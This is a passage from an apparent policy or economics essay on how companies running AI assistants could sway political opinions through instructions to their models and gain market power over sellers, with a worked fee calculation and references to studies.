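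In these results, much of the power lies with whoever trains or instructs the model, as in the experiment with sponsored books. They also fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that standard models left political attitudes unchanged. An experiment can measure how far a conversation with a chatbot moves opinions, but its participants are recruited to have that conversation. A campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and rival campaigns could use chatbots too. People already consult popular assistants every day, so a hidden political instruction in one of them would be more worrying than a chatbot that a party runs openly.

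### A few advisers between sellers and buyers

The companies that run popular assistants may also gain power over sellers. Suppose a product suits 300 shoppers, who each consult one assistant and buy only what it recommends. If two assistants split these shoppers evenly and the seller earns 1 per sale, each assistant controls access to 150 sales and can demand a fee of almost 150 for recommending the product. With ten assistants, each could demand almost 30, and the seller would still pay out nearly everything it earned.

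Adding more assistants therefore doesn't help the seller as long as each shopper consults only one. If every shopper consulted both of the original two and bought whenever either recommended the product, the seller would need only one of them. The assistants would then have to compete for the seller's business, and the fee would fall towards zero.

This calculation assumes that sellers have no other route to customers, but they also have shops, websites and ordinary search engines. Bansal and colleagues' market includes no fees to the platform, so it provides no evidence of what a dominant assistant would charge. Chu and Hou's results suggest why a seller might pay, since unknown brands without persuasive claims got no recommendations once a rival made such claims. A regulator could measure market power directly by tracking how much of a seller's trade comes through each assistant, what the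 seller pays for it, and how many users ask a second assistant before buying.
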